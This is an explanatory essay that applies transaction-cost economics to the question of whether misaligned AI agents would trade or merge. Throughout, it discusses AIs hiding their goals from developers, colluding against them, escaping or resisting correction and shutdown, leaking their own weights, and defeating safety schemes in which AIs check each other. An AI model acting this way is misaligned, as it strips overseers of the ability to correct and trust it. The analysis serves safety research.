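# Would Misaligned AI Agents Merge or Trade? The Transaction-Cost Theory of the Firm Applied to AI

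## Why firms exist, and what it would mean for AI agents to merge

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that explains why some work is done inside organisations, under a manager's direction, while other work is bought from independent parties. A car maker, for example, may press its own body panels but buy its tyres. Economists explain such choices largely by comparing costs. Besides paying the price, a buyer has to find a supplier, bargain, write down terms, check the goods and pursue any supplier who cheats. Economists call these efforts transaction costs. Doing the work in-house avoids many of them but adds the cost of running another department.

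The same comparison applies, in theory, to AI agents, meaning software systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) observed in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, that two AIs that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, just as two companies can. The choice matters most if the agents are misaligned, that is, pursuing goals that their developers and users did not intend and would reject. People might then face either several such agents trading with one another or a single merged one.

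### Coase's question

Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as coordinated by prices. If labour earns more in one use than in another, workers move until the gap closes, without anyone planning it. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker inside a company changes departments because a manager orders it, not because prices changed. Firms therefore rely on planning even within a market economy, and Coase asked why they exist at all if prices can do the coordinating.

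Coase rejected several simple explanations for why firms exist. He doubted that they exist because people accept lower pay to work under a boss, since more people seemed to prefer independence. He also rejected the idea that people pay for the chance to give orders, because most bosses are paid to do it. Specialists' work has to be coordinated, but prices already do that. A sales tax favours firms because it applies to a purchase but not to the same transfer between two departments, though Coase doubted that taxes had brought firms into existence.

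Coase's own answer was that using prices costs something. Buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with a few. If ten people each had to contract with all the others, they would need 45 agreements, but if one of them employs the other nine, they need only nine. An employment contract can also leave the details of the work open. For a certain pay, the employee agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits, and the employer fills in the details once it knows what the work requires. This suits a buyer who needs help over a long period but cannot specify it in advance. Coase thought direction was the defining feature of a firm, and he found the same feature in English employment law, under which an employer may tell an employee how to do the work but a customer may not tell a contractor.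 He acknowledged that the line is blurred, because direction is a matter of degree.

If firms save costs, why does one big firm not produce everything? Coase's answer was that organising also has a cost, which he expected to rise as a firm takes on more, mainly because of diminishing returns to management. He concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it.

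### Make or buy

A hotel illustrates the rule. It needs laundry, bread, gardening, bookkeeping and airport transfers, and it can buy each from outside or use its own staff. Assume the work itself costs the same either way and only the cost of arranging it differs. Buying any one service costs €10,000 a year in searching, haggling, checking and disputing bills. Organising the first service in-house takes €4,000 of management time, the second €6,000, the third €8,000, the fourth €10,000 and the fifth €13,000, because the manager has less attention to give each one. The hotel saves €12,000 by bringing in three services. It gains nothing from the fourth and would lose €3,000 on the fifth. If a booking website cuts the cost of buying to €7,000, the hotel should keep only two in-house. Some inventions lower both kinds of cost, as Coase remarked of the telephone, and the result then depends on which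 falls more.

Taking over a supplier is a bigger step than taking over one task. The laundry that washes the hotel's sheets also runs vans, buys detergent and serves a hospital, and a hotel that took it over would have to manage all of that. Under Coase's condition for such a takeover, the buyer's cost of organising the supplier's work may exceed the supplier's own cost by no more than the cost of the market exchange that the takeover removes. Suppose the laundry's owner organises the business for €50,000 a year, and dealings between the laundry and the hotel cost €10,000 a year. The takeover would save money if the hotel could organise the business for €57,000, which adds €7,000 in management costs, but not if it needed €65,000, which adds €15,000.

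Managers know this as the make-or-buy decision. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) applies it to company software, where the standard prediction is that a firm writes its own programs for processes peculiar to it and buys generic ones, such as payroll. Studies broadly support this prediction, with exceptions such as when the vendor market is immature. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Oliver Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory as a whole by 2006 and called them broadly corroborative. He also warned that anyone can find some transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. A high cost of trading explains a merger only if merging costs less. The warning applies with more force to AI, where nobody has a comparable body of tests.

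### Bounded rationality and opportunism

Coase left largely open the question of which transactions a firm should handle internally. The American economist Williamson took up that question, starting from two assumptions about the people making the transactions.

The assumption about their minds is bounded rationality, which he took from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. People try to choose well, but they cannot foresee everything or think everything through, so a complicated contract will have gaps.

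Williamson's assumption about motives is opportunism, which *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". This includes lying, stealing and cheating, but the guile is more often subtler, as when a supplier discloses only half the facts or lets a customer keep a false belief that suits the supplier. The book contrasts opportunism with two milder dispositions. A simple self-interest seeker drives a hard bargain but answers questions truthfully and keeps the agreement. An obedient agent pursues no interests of its own. The book's example is the robot, which is obedient within a limited range.

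The theory has much to explain only if both assumptions hold. Parties with unlimited foresight would settle every eventuality in one initial bargain. Parties without guile could leave gaps in the contract and add a general clause promising to disclose what they know, maximise joint profit and share it in a fixed ratio. Because each would keep the promise, the gaps would do no harm. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, concluded that without opportunism most complex contracts and most hierarchy would vanish. (He added a condition about assets, because if neither side has invested in anything that is worth less with another partner, each can walk away from a cheat.) The essay *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* objects that contracts also fail for several other reasons. That seems right, since two honest parties can read the same clause differently, and their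 honesty doesn't settle which reading they meant. AI agents that didn't lie to each other would therefore still have some transaction costs.

How well do the two assumptions describe a misaligned AI agent? *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes alignment as the problem of ensuring that a system acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Developers can fail to do this without noticing. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare a developer's training objective to a contract with unavoidable gaps. Even a system that plainly optimises something may therefore be optimising the wrong thing.

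An agent whose principals would reject its goals must hide them to keep pursuing them, so it is almost by definition willing to use guile towards humans. It will also use guile towards other AI agents if it gives no weight to their interests or to keeping its word. A misaligned agent isn't necessarily opportunistic, because misalignment concerns its goals and opportunism concerns what it will do to achieve them. An agent with unwanted goals and a firm rule against lying would be one of Williamson's simple self-interest seekers, and the transaction costs of dealing with it would be much lower. Catastrophe scenarios usually assume that misaligned agents have no such rule, which makes them opportunistic by definition.

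A misaligned agent is also more thoroughly opportunistic than the people Williamson had in mind. He thought that most people are well socialised and think little about cheating, and that safeguards protect them from a determined minority. Two misaligned agents have no shared upbringing, so each has to expect that the other will break an agreement whenever it benefits from doing so, although a far-sighted agent may find that it seldom benefits.

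Bounded rationality applies only partly to AI agents. They can process far more information than a human negotiator can, so they could write longer contracts that cover many more contingencies. But *Will AI Trade?* (2025) points out that finite computing resources still limit them. Much of what agent A has to foresee is also the behaviour of agent B, and if B is as capable as A, B's possible moves become harder to list as fast as A gets better at listing them. Their contracts would still have some gaps, though perhaps in different places from those in human contracts.

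### Two agents, a data centre and a chip plant

Suppose two misaligned agents, A and B, have different goals. A runs a data centre and wants more chips, while B designs and makes chips and wants computing power for its design work. It matters little what their goals are, as long as neither agent would be content to see the other's goal fulfilled instead of its own.

Applying the theory to AI agents requires counterparts for its assets, owners, employees and courts. The assets are compute (chips and the electricity to run them), model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves), data, money, and access (passwords, permissions and people who will do as an agent asks). Unlike chips, weights can be copied, which matters for trade. If B gives A a copy of its weights, B still has them, but it can't be sure of getting the copy back.

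Ownership is harder to apply to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh note that agents lack the systems of identity and registration through which people and companies own property, sign contracts and sue. A legislature could grant agents legal personhood, but that would require each agent to have assets in its own name that a court could seize. Until then, A "owns" the data centre only in that it decides what the machines do and can keep others out. Even this control depends on the human staff, who may notice and cut the power. By Coase's test, an employee is an agent that takes direction within limits, so B would become A's employee if A could tell it which chips to make and how.

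Two agents could hardly ask a court to enforce a bargain they had struck behind their developers' backs, and there is no obvious substitute. They would have to rely on each other's interest in future dealings, on a third agent both trust, or on a technical device that makes cheating impossible. Outside enforcement matters less within a human firm because, as Williamson put it in his lecture, the firm is its own final court of appeal. Likewise, if A directed B, A would settle their disputes.

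### What "merging" can mean

People use the word "merge" for at least three different events, and the theory treats them very differently.

Dai meant a merger of goals. A and B build a new AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (a utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it), and they transfer all their information and physical assets to it. In symbols, the new system maximises

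U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much A's goals count. Suppose the new system has to decide what to do with the next batch of chips, and that the two agents have agreed on a common scale from 0 to 10. Using the chips for A's project scores 10 for A and 2 for B. A shared project scores 6 and 7, and B's project 1 and 10. With w = 0.5 the weighted scores are 6, 6.5 and 5.5, and the system picks the shared project. With w = 0.6 they are 6.8, 6.4 and 4.6, and it picks A's. The agents therefore have a good deal to bargain over before they merge, and in principle nothing afterwards. Dai added that agents able to modify themselves need not build a new AI: each could adopt the combined function and carry on as a separate system.

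Under common control, A gains the power to direct B's chip plant, but B keeps its original goals. Most company takeovers work this way. The acquired firm's engineers do not adopt the buyer's goals, so somebody has to supervise them. Merger of goals and common control are both forms of integration in Coase's sense, because a single decision-maker now organises dealings that previously took place through a market, but only common control leaves a subordinate with reasons to cheat.

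The remaining case is many copies of one model. If A copies itself onto ten thousand more machines, it has grown but has not integrated with another agent. The blogger xuenay (2016) asked how one would distinguish several AIs that share all their information from one AI with many subunits, and suggested that the difference may be one of degree. The economic analysis depends on whether the copies' goals conflict. They don't conflict if all the copies aim for the same state of the world, but copies that each aim for a high score for themselves are rivals, even if their weights are identical.

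An alliance differs from all of these because A and B coordinate against a third party but keep their own goals and assets, and can leave. Conquest differs because B does not agree to it. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models conquest as a matter of timing. The first powerful AI prevails if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second AI's lag behind it plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. For example, with an average lag of 15 days, a defence time of 3 and an attack time of 30, the model gives a chance of about 0.3 percent that only one AI survives. With a lag of 60 days and an attack time of 6, a single survivor is almost certain. An agent in that position does not need to compare the costs of trading and merging, because it can take what it wants. It might then delete B or keep it working under common control.

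| Arrangement | Goals that guide the assets | Who controls the assets | B's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of goals | An agreed mix of A's and B's | One combined system, or agents with the same combined goal | Yes |
| Common control | A's | A, with B working under it | Usually |
| Many copies of A | A's | The copies | No B involved |
| Alliance | Each agent's own | Each agent its own | Yes, and B can withdraw it |
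| Conquest | A's | A | No |

Labels in the literature do not always match these distinctions. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-1, enter "something akin to" a corporate merger so that neither can betray the other. Hundreds of thousands of instances of both then work side by side throughout a Chinese AI company. Later in the story, however, Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor negotiate separate shares of outer space, 25 percent for one and 50 percent for the other. Agents that had merged their goals would not need separate shares, so the arrangement is closer to a very tight alliance. The three surviving AIs go on to design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the division of resources among them. Although this resembles Dai's merger, Consensus-1 functions more like a court,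 because its designers keep their own goals and expect to collect their own resources.

### One adversary or several

Whether agents like A and B would merge affects how people might survive them. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes a singleton, a single top-level decision-maker that no rival can challenge, from a handful of competing AIs and from a world of very many AIs that trade under human laws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several powerful AIs are safer for humanity than one. If one AI in ten turns out aligned, a singleton would have a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, while a large population would include a tenth that sides with people. They concede that people could die as bystanders in wars between AIs. Their comparison also assumes that the AIs stay separate. If the other nine-tenths merged, the aligned tenth would face one opponent with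 nine times its strength.

Others doubt that rivalry among AIs would protect anyone. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people who rely on such rivalry to a few children governing a city of feuding sociopaths, who will stop feuding once they can seize the children's treasure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the narrower point that safety schemes in which AIs check one another depend on the AIs having different objectives, and fail if the AIs collude. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that rivalry could even hasten an attack, because one of two misaligned AIs might move against humans early to get ahead of the other.

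Agents can collude without merging, though. In Coase's comparison, they merge only if integrating costs less than trading. Suppose A and B would gain 100 by working together against their developers, and that doing so would cost them 30 through trade or 45 through a merger. They would trade, and people would face two cooperating adversaries. The agents would leave each other alone only if both costs exceeded 100. If people raised the cost of trading to 60, for instance by blocking the channels through which the agents pay each other, but left the cost of merging at 45, the agents would merge.

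## Wei Dai's argument that AIs would rather merge than trade

Dai expected merging to cost AIs so much less than trading that a whole society of them might merge into one. The argument fits on a page and contains no figures. Less than two months later, Dai published two counterexamples to it, and others have since proposed fixes and raised further objections.

### The argument

Dai began with companies, which pay for bargaining and enforcement when they trade with each other. They also miss some worthwhile deals because each knows things the other does not. Suppose company B would sell a batch of chips for anything above 70, and the chips are worth 80 to company A. If A cannot tell good chips from faulty ones and so offers only 60, the deal falls through and they lose the 10 they could have shared.

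Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise because the people who carry out a task don't share the goals of those who direct it. When a hotel buys the laundry it uses, the laundry's manager may start to pad the budget or neglect the machines, since the profit now goes to the hotel. For as long as it owns the laundry, the hotel has to pay for supervision and absorb any losses the supervisor misses.

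AIs might escape these lasting costs by merging their goals. Once A and B have handed everything to their joint successor, nobody with a different goal is left to supervise. They need to check only once, during construction, that the successor will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what program an existing AI runs. The post doesn't say why. One plausible reason is that two builders can choose a simple design and watch every step, whereas an existing agent could show inspectors one program and run another.

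Dai also assumed that trading would cost AIs as much as before, so the choice is between a recurring cost and a one-time cost. Suppose trading costs A and B 10 a year. Putting B under A's control costs 20 to arrange and then 8 a year in agency costs. Merging their goals costs 60, for building and checking the successor, and nothing afterwards. Over three years, trade is cheapest at 30, compared with 44 for common control and 60 for merging goals. Over twenty years, trade costs 200, common control 180 and merging goals 60. However much it costs to check the successor, merging goals becomes the cheapest arrangement if the agents last long enough.

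Misaligned agents may expect to be shut down before a merger is worth its cost. An agent that faces a one-in-four chance of shutdown each year can expect to trade for four years on average, which at 10 a year would cost 40. It would not spend 60 on a merger unless merging also made it harder to shut down.

Dai extended the argument from pairs of agents to whole societies. If any two AIs gain by merging, so do the next two, until perhaps only a singleton remains, maximising a weighted average of all the original goals. Coase's firms stop growing because the cost of organising rises with size. Dai's argument includes no similar limit, since a successor without agency costs has no obvious reason to become harder to run as it grows.

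The argument also assumes that an AI maximises a function, although Dai had earlier disputed that intelligence amounts to that. A mind might also want answers to philosophical questions, for instance. Dai replies in the post that once a mind has satisfied such wants, its remaining goals can be treated as optimisation. That may be true, but satisfying them first could delay the merger for a long time.

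### Why the process might stop at two

Some minds may be unable to merge into a successor but able to rewrite themselves to share a combined utility function. Each then has to be sure that the other has really changed, because an agent that only pretended to change would keep its old goals while its partner worked partly on its behalf. Dai suggested that a trusted third party could verify the change, but noticed that this works only until two blocs remain. With five agents, for example, C can inspect A and B while they adopt a common function, which leaves four blocs. Two more rounds leave two blocs and no third party to inspect them.

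The process could stop even sooner. When three equal blocs remain, the one that supervises the other two as they merge would then face a rival twice its size, so it has a reason to refuse the job or do it badly. People would then face two or three large adversaries rather than one. This limit does not apply to agents that build a successor together, because both can watch the construction themselves.

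### Sixty percent of the universe

In a September correction, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) pointed out that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory.

In one of the post's two examples, one AI's goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and another's is to turn it into staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

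A successor that gives their scores equal weight will pursue whichever target it is more likely to reach. If it has a 95 percent chance of reaching the paperclip target and a 94 percent chance of reaching the staple target, it will pursue paperclips and ignore staples. The staple agent can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Changing the weights only changes which agent gets everything, except at the one weighting that leaves the successor indifferent.

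Both agents might accept a coin toss between the two goals, which would give each nearly an even chance of success. But a successor that maximises expected utility has no reason to toss the coin. In the example, it values the toss at 0.945, the average of 0.95 and 0.94, and choosing paperclips outright at 0.95. To prefer the toss, it would have to value a gamble above both of its possible outcomes, which the standard theory rules out. Dai concluded that the theory describes individuals and may not suit machines that represent groups.

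A later suggestion was to toss the coin before the successor exists. The agents give up their assets, toss a coin they both trust, and then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. That AI can be an ordinary maximiser. The coin can be weighted. If the paperclip agent would win a war with probability 60 percent and the staple agent with probability 20 percent, a toss weighted 70 to 30 gives them chances of about 67 and 28 percent, and both do better than by fighting. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and would back out if it could, so the agents have to put their assets beyond their own reach before the toss, which brings back a problem of enforcement.

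The problem also arises with goals other than targets like 60 percent. If one agent values every extra paperclip equally, the other values every extra staple equally, and the two items cost the same to make, a weighted sum is highest when the successor makes only the item the weights favour. A weighted sum leads to a compromise only where sharing is worth more than the average of the extremes. That was true of A and B's shared project, which scored 6 for A and 7 for B, while their separate projects averaged 5.5 for A and 6 for B. Agents with goals like A's and B's could merge on a fixed weighting, while others would need a lottery.

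### The combination lock

Dai's other example concerns beliefs rather than goals. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because their prior beliefs differed.

If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own guess. That is more than 2, so each will try. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each combination a probability of 0.45. A guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the new AI keeps the dollars. Each original AI foresees this and refuses to merge, because it would get 2 from merging and expects 2.7 on its own.

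At least one agent is wrong, since the lock has only one combination. An onlooker might well prefer the merged AI's caution, but each agent judges the merger by its own beliefs and thinks the other is mistaken. Sharing evidence would not resolve the disagreement if it comes from their priors. The example contradicts the wording of Dai's original proposal, which defined the successor as combining both agents' priors as well as their utility functions.

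Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a successor has to do instead. Critch looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. When the parties' beliefs differ, such a policy has to maximise

w_A · P_A(observations) · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B(observations) · E_B[U_B].

Here w_A and w_B are the weights agreed at the start. P_A is the probability, under A's initial beliefs, of what the machine has since observed, and E_A is A's estimate of how well an action will serve A's goals. P_B and E_B are defined the same way for B. The machine therefore uses each party's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and over time it gives more weight to whichever party predicted better. If the parties share beliefs, the probabilities cancel out, leaving the fixed weighted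 sum.

Critch gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure that they will show a green one. Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if the sensors show red and gives it to Bob if they show green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. If the weights start equal and the tint is red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice the cake. Critch proved that every robot with fixed weights does worse than this for at least one of them.

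The rule makes more mergers acceptable. If A and B keep separate claims to their dollars and winnings, a successor that follows it will try both combinations on the safe, because it uses the beliefs of the agent that made each guess, and so values each at 2.7. But the rule works as a bet, which either agent can lose. If each new observation is half as likely under B's beliefs as under A's, ten observations reduce B's weight relative to A's by a factor of 1,024. B would have agreed to this beforehand but would want to leave afterwards, so the arrangement, like the coin toss, works only if nobody can withdraw.

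### Building the successor together

A 2009 proposal called secure joint construction gives A and B a way to check their successor. They agree on a program and build a new machine to run it, each watching the work. Both then transfer their assets to the machine and shut down. To make transferring safe, they program the machine so that if only one of them transfers its assets, the machine acts exactly as that one would. It carries out the compromise only if both have transferred.

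Wei Dai's proposal implies that supervising the construction of a merged AI once can replace all later spending on enforcement. It does not reduce the cost of bargaining, and it assumes that the necessary technology exists.

The proposal also weakens the case for merging. It grew out of an earlier idea for how a single AI could prove what program it runs, by building a new machine while its partner watches and moving its assets there. Two agents that can do this could each rebuild themselves to keep their contracts, then go on trading with their own goals intact. The proposal included the conjecture that the two techniques make the same agreements possible. If so, easier checking lowers the cost of trading as well as the cost of merging, and Dai was wrong to hold the cost of trading fixed. Merging would still require one construction instead of two, and it would avoid repeated bargaining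 and the loss of deals to hidden information.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more gradual version. Two superintelligent AIs supervise the construction of a third that both trust, then hand over power to it in small portions. If each transfers 1 percent of its assets at a time and stops when the other falls behind, cheating gains an AI an advantage of only about 1 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people could not make such a deal with an AI because they cannot read its mind well enough to tell whether it will keep its word once it is far more capable.

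In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs that design Consensus-1 are fairly but not entirely certain that they have built their agreement into its goals. If Dai's single check leaves a 5 percent chance that the successor wants something else, each parent is risking everything it has, whereas in a bad trade it might lose one batch of chips. The check also has to hold for the future, because the successor will go on learning and may rewrite parts of itself. The successor has a reason to preserve its goals, since changing them would make them harder to achieve. But if they drift anyway, nobody with the original goals will be left to correct them.

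### An AI that people can correct

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) drew two consequences for people from the argument. The first is that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The post also suggests that a corrigible AI, one that lets people shut it down or change how it works, apparently could not merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

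Suppose A's developer can correct A and any successor A helps to build, while B has escaped its developer's control. If their joint successor accepts correction from A's developer, B has given its chip plant to a system whose goals a human company can rewrite. The company would remove B's goals as soon as it learned of them, so no weighting would compensate B for the risk. If the successor doesn't accept correction, A has helped to build something outside its developer's control, which is what corrigibility was meant to prevent. Two AIs that answer to different companies have a milder version of this problem, because the companies could agree to share control.

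This helps safety because corrigible AIs would not disappear into a merger with misaligned ones. But if merging really is much more efficient than trading, they would have to compete with rivals that merge freely, and developers would be under pressure to give up corrigibility. The 2019 post stresses this drawback, arguing that a method for keeping an AI safe and competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. The drawback is smaller if merging is only slightly more efficient, because a corrigible AI then loses little by trading.

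### No function to average

In the long debate that followed the post, several readers doubted that advanced AIs would have explicit utility functions. An AI's goals may be spread across a neural network in a form that nobody can extract or write down, and two AIs would then have no explicit functions to average.

Defenders of the argument replied that the agents could merge without writing down their goals. They could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If the goals are too entangled with the rest of the network, the agents could still negotiate a compromise and build a successor that follows it. Defenders also expected AIs that improve themselves to end up with explicit goals, because such goals are harder for others to manipulate and make coordination easier. They therefore expected AIs with separable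 goals to outcompete the rest.

These replies are about the long run and don't show that agents built from today's neural networks could merge easily. Engineers already combine language models by averaging their weights, but that is not the same as making one agent pursue the goals of two. So the objection doesn't rule out merging, but it does mean that merging would be harder, especially for agents with complicated goals. An AI that wants only paperclips would be easier to merge with than one that has absorbed a mixture of human values, which would put the AI with human values at a disadvantage.

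### Haggling over the weights

A merger requires only one bargain, over the weights, but that bargain covers everything the agents will ever do. In A and B's choice among three projects, the successor switches from the shared project to A's when A's weight passes 5/9 (about 0.556). Moving A's weight from 0.55 to 0.56 therefore raises what A gets from 6 to 10 and lowers what B gets from 7 to 2. Agents that know this will bargain hard over a difference of 0.01.

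Readers of the 2019 post disagreed about how much this matters. Some argued that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle. Large companies waste effort on shirking, monitoring and infighting because no one can enforce an agreement to stop, even if everyone might gain from one. Others pointed to children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and wars as counterexamples. Another participant thought AIs would find enforcement fairly easy but bargaining hard, mainly because nobody has found a clear line between bargaining and extortion.

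Opportunism makes the bargaining harder. Critch noted that Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without Bob to get a higher weight, and might also misreport her beliefs. Critch's proof assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs. It yields a range of optimal policies, including one that serves only Alice, but does not determine which one to use. If the parties cannot agree, Critch expects them to fall back on separate machines.

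In its research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk looks for ways to lower the stakes of bargaining. It studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever its original strategy was, without requiring the agents to agree on what is fair. However, the Center warns that AIs might commit early to strategies that rule out such improvements. Greater intelligence alone may therefore not make it easy to bargain over weights.

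### Partners that can copy themselves

Some readers also suspected that AIs would make worse partners than people. A program can copy itself elsewhere and break an agreement under another name, while a person has only one body and so can't easily cheat and disappear. AIs may also differ far more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make them harder to predict.

The usual reply is that AIs can show each other their programs and memories. But an agent may choose what to show, and others could exploit one that always showed everything honestly. Greater intelligence helps with both cheating and detecting cheating, and nobody has shown which it helps more.

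Mergers are especially vulnerable to copying. Joint construction lets B inspect the new machine, but B can't tell from this whether A has left a copy of itself on a server somewhere, with its old goals and some hidden money. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 arranges for its weights to leak onto every platform it can reach, so no partner could be sure of having the only copy. The damage is limited, because a hidden copy has only what its parent withheld, while the successor has everything else. Still, B can never finish checking for copies, so some of the policing costs that the merger was supposed to end would continue.

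### Which costs decide the question

Each premise of the argument depends on costs that Dai did not estimate.

| Premise | Costs it depends on |
|---|---|
| Trading is expensive enough to be worth escaping | What agents lose when a partner leaves or demands better terms after they have invested |
| AIs cannot enforce trades more cheaply than companies can | The price of making agreements hold without courts |
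| Hidden information keeps blocking good deals | The cost of communicating, and of proving that a message is true |
| One check of the successor is enough | The cost of specifying its goals for situations nobody foresaw, and the loss if the specification is wrong |
| A merged AI has no lasting agency costs, whatever its size | The cost of coordinating and supervising its own parts |

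## Asset specificity: which investments tie agents together

The cost of trading depends partly on what each side has built for the other. Economists measure this by asset specificity: how much value an investment loses if its owner has to use it outside the relationship that prompted it. Suppose the laundry that serves a hotel buys a delivery van for €50,000. If the hotel left, the van would still be worth €45,000 for serving other customers. The laundry also pays €50,000 for a press that folds only the hotel's unusually wide sheets, and this would be worth €10,000 elsewhere. Specificity can be written as

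k = 1 − (value elsewhere ÷ value in present use),

which gives 0.1 for the van and 0.8 for the press.

Williamson distinguished six kinds of specificity, and the laundry could face all of them. The press has physical specificity. Staff who learn the hotel's peculiar stock system have specific human skills. A laundry built next door to the hotel is specific to its site. A second washing machine, bought only because the hotel promised a large order, is a dedicated asset because, although the machine is ordinary, other customers may not need the extra capacity. Spending on a joint brand is also specific, since it is worth little after a split. The last kind is timing, which matters if the hotel needs clean sheets by two o'clock and no other laundry can step in at noon, even if a dozen could take over next month.

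### From many partners to one

Before the hotel signs a contract, five laundries may each bid €100,000 a year. The winner buys the special press, which accounts for €10,000 of that. When the contract comes up for renewal, the winner has a working press that it has already paid for, so it could cover its remaining costs with €90,000. A rival would have to buy its own press and charge €100,000. Competition no longer determines the price within that range, so the hotel and the winner have to bargain over it. Williamson called this change from many bidders to a few the Fundamental Transformation.

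Dependence can also build up without a deliberate purchase, because people who work together pick up know-how that is of little use with anyone else. The parties can sometimes avoid specificity. The hotel could switch to standard sheets, which any laundry can fold, though they would fit its beds less well.

Asset specificity does harm only when the contract leaves some cases uncovered. If one side has made an investment it cannot redeploy, either party can exploit a gap in the contract through hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner that would lose by leaving.

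### Three cost curves

Williamson compared three ways of organising a transaction: the market, the firm (which he called hierarchy) and hybrids between them. In a market, each side keeps its own profits, so it works hard to cut costs and responds quickly when prices change, but neither side can order the other to change its plans. In a firm, a manager can order both departments to change their plans, but the departments have less reason to cut costs because the savings go to the whole firm.

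Williamson illustrated the value of such orders with Boeing, which relied on outside suppliers more than ever before for its 787 airliner. By late 2007, suppliers busy with their own problems were neglecting the aircraft as a whole, and serious delays followed. Boeing eased the problem in 2009 by buying the fuselage supplier.

A hybrid keeps two separate owners but adds safeguards to their contract. Williamson's example is a 32-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. Safeguards can include audits, duties to disclose information, private arbitration, or an exchange of "hostages", in which each side puts up something it would lose by cheating. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) describes how companies protect specific investments without merging by combining explicit contract terms with the value of their reputations.

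All three arrangements cost more as specificity rises, but at different rates. In an invented example, the annual cost is 2 + 30k for a plain market exchange, 5 + 15k for a hybrid and 10 + 5k for a firm, where k is the degree of specificity.

| Specificity (k) | Market | Hybrid | Firm | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Market |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | Market |
| 0.3 | 11 | 9.5 | 11.5 | Hybrid |
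| 0.8 | 26 | 17 | 14 | Firm |

The firm starts out most expensive because managers and weaker incentives add costs even when nobody needs coordinating. Its costs rise slowly because a manager can settle the disputes that specific investments cause. The market starts out cheapest, but its costs rise steeply because the parties have more to fight over as they lose alternatives. With these figures, the hybrid becomes cheaper than the market at k = 0.2, and the firm becomes cheaper than the hybrid at k = 0.5.

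A model by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) produces a similar order but separates the size of the investment from its specificity. The buyer uses the open market if suppliers have few costs they cannot recover. If those costs are large, the buyer signs a framework agreement with one independent supplier when specificity is low, and owns the asset and employs the supplier when specificity is high.

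Uncertainty raises the expected cost of specificity. In a formal model that Williamson built with the economist Steven Tadelis, a buyer bears the cost of haggling over a change only if an event upsets the contract and no other supplier can do the altered work. The expected cost therefore depends on the product of these two probabilities, the second of which is the model's measure of specificity. In the model's worked example, the firm is cheaper than the market once this product exceeds 0.5. The threshold for specificity is therefore 0.5 if something is certain to upset the contract, and about 0.83 if the chance of an upset is 0.6. If the chance is below 0.5, the market is cheaper however specific the asset is.

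Frequency has a less certain effect. A company is more likely to set up a department for a service it needs daily than for one it needs once a decade, because daily use can recover the cost. But daily dealings also give an outside supplier a reason to behave well, because it wants to keep the business. Williamson and Tadelis left frequency out of their model for this reason.

### How well the theory predicts what firms do

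*Vertical Integration and Market Structure* (Bresnahan and Levin, 2012) reviews the classic tests. Monteverde and Teece (1982) studied how Ford and General Motors obtained car components. They called a component specific if the company was its only buyer, and measured the technical know-how it required by its estimated engineering cost. They counted a component as made in-house if the company produced more than a set share of it by cost. The companies were more likely to make a component in-house if it was specific, and also if it required more know-how.

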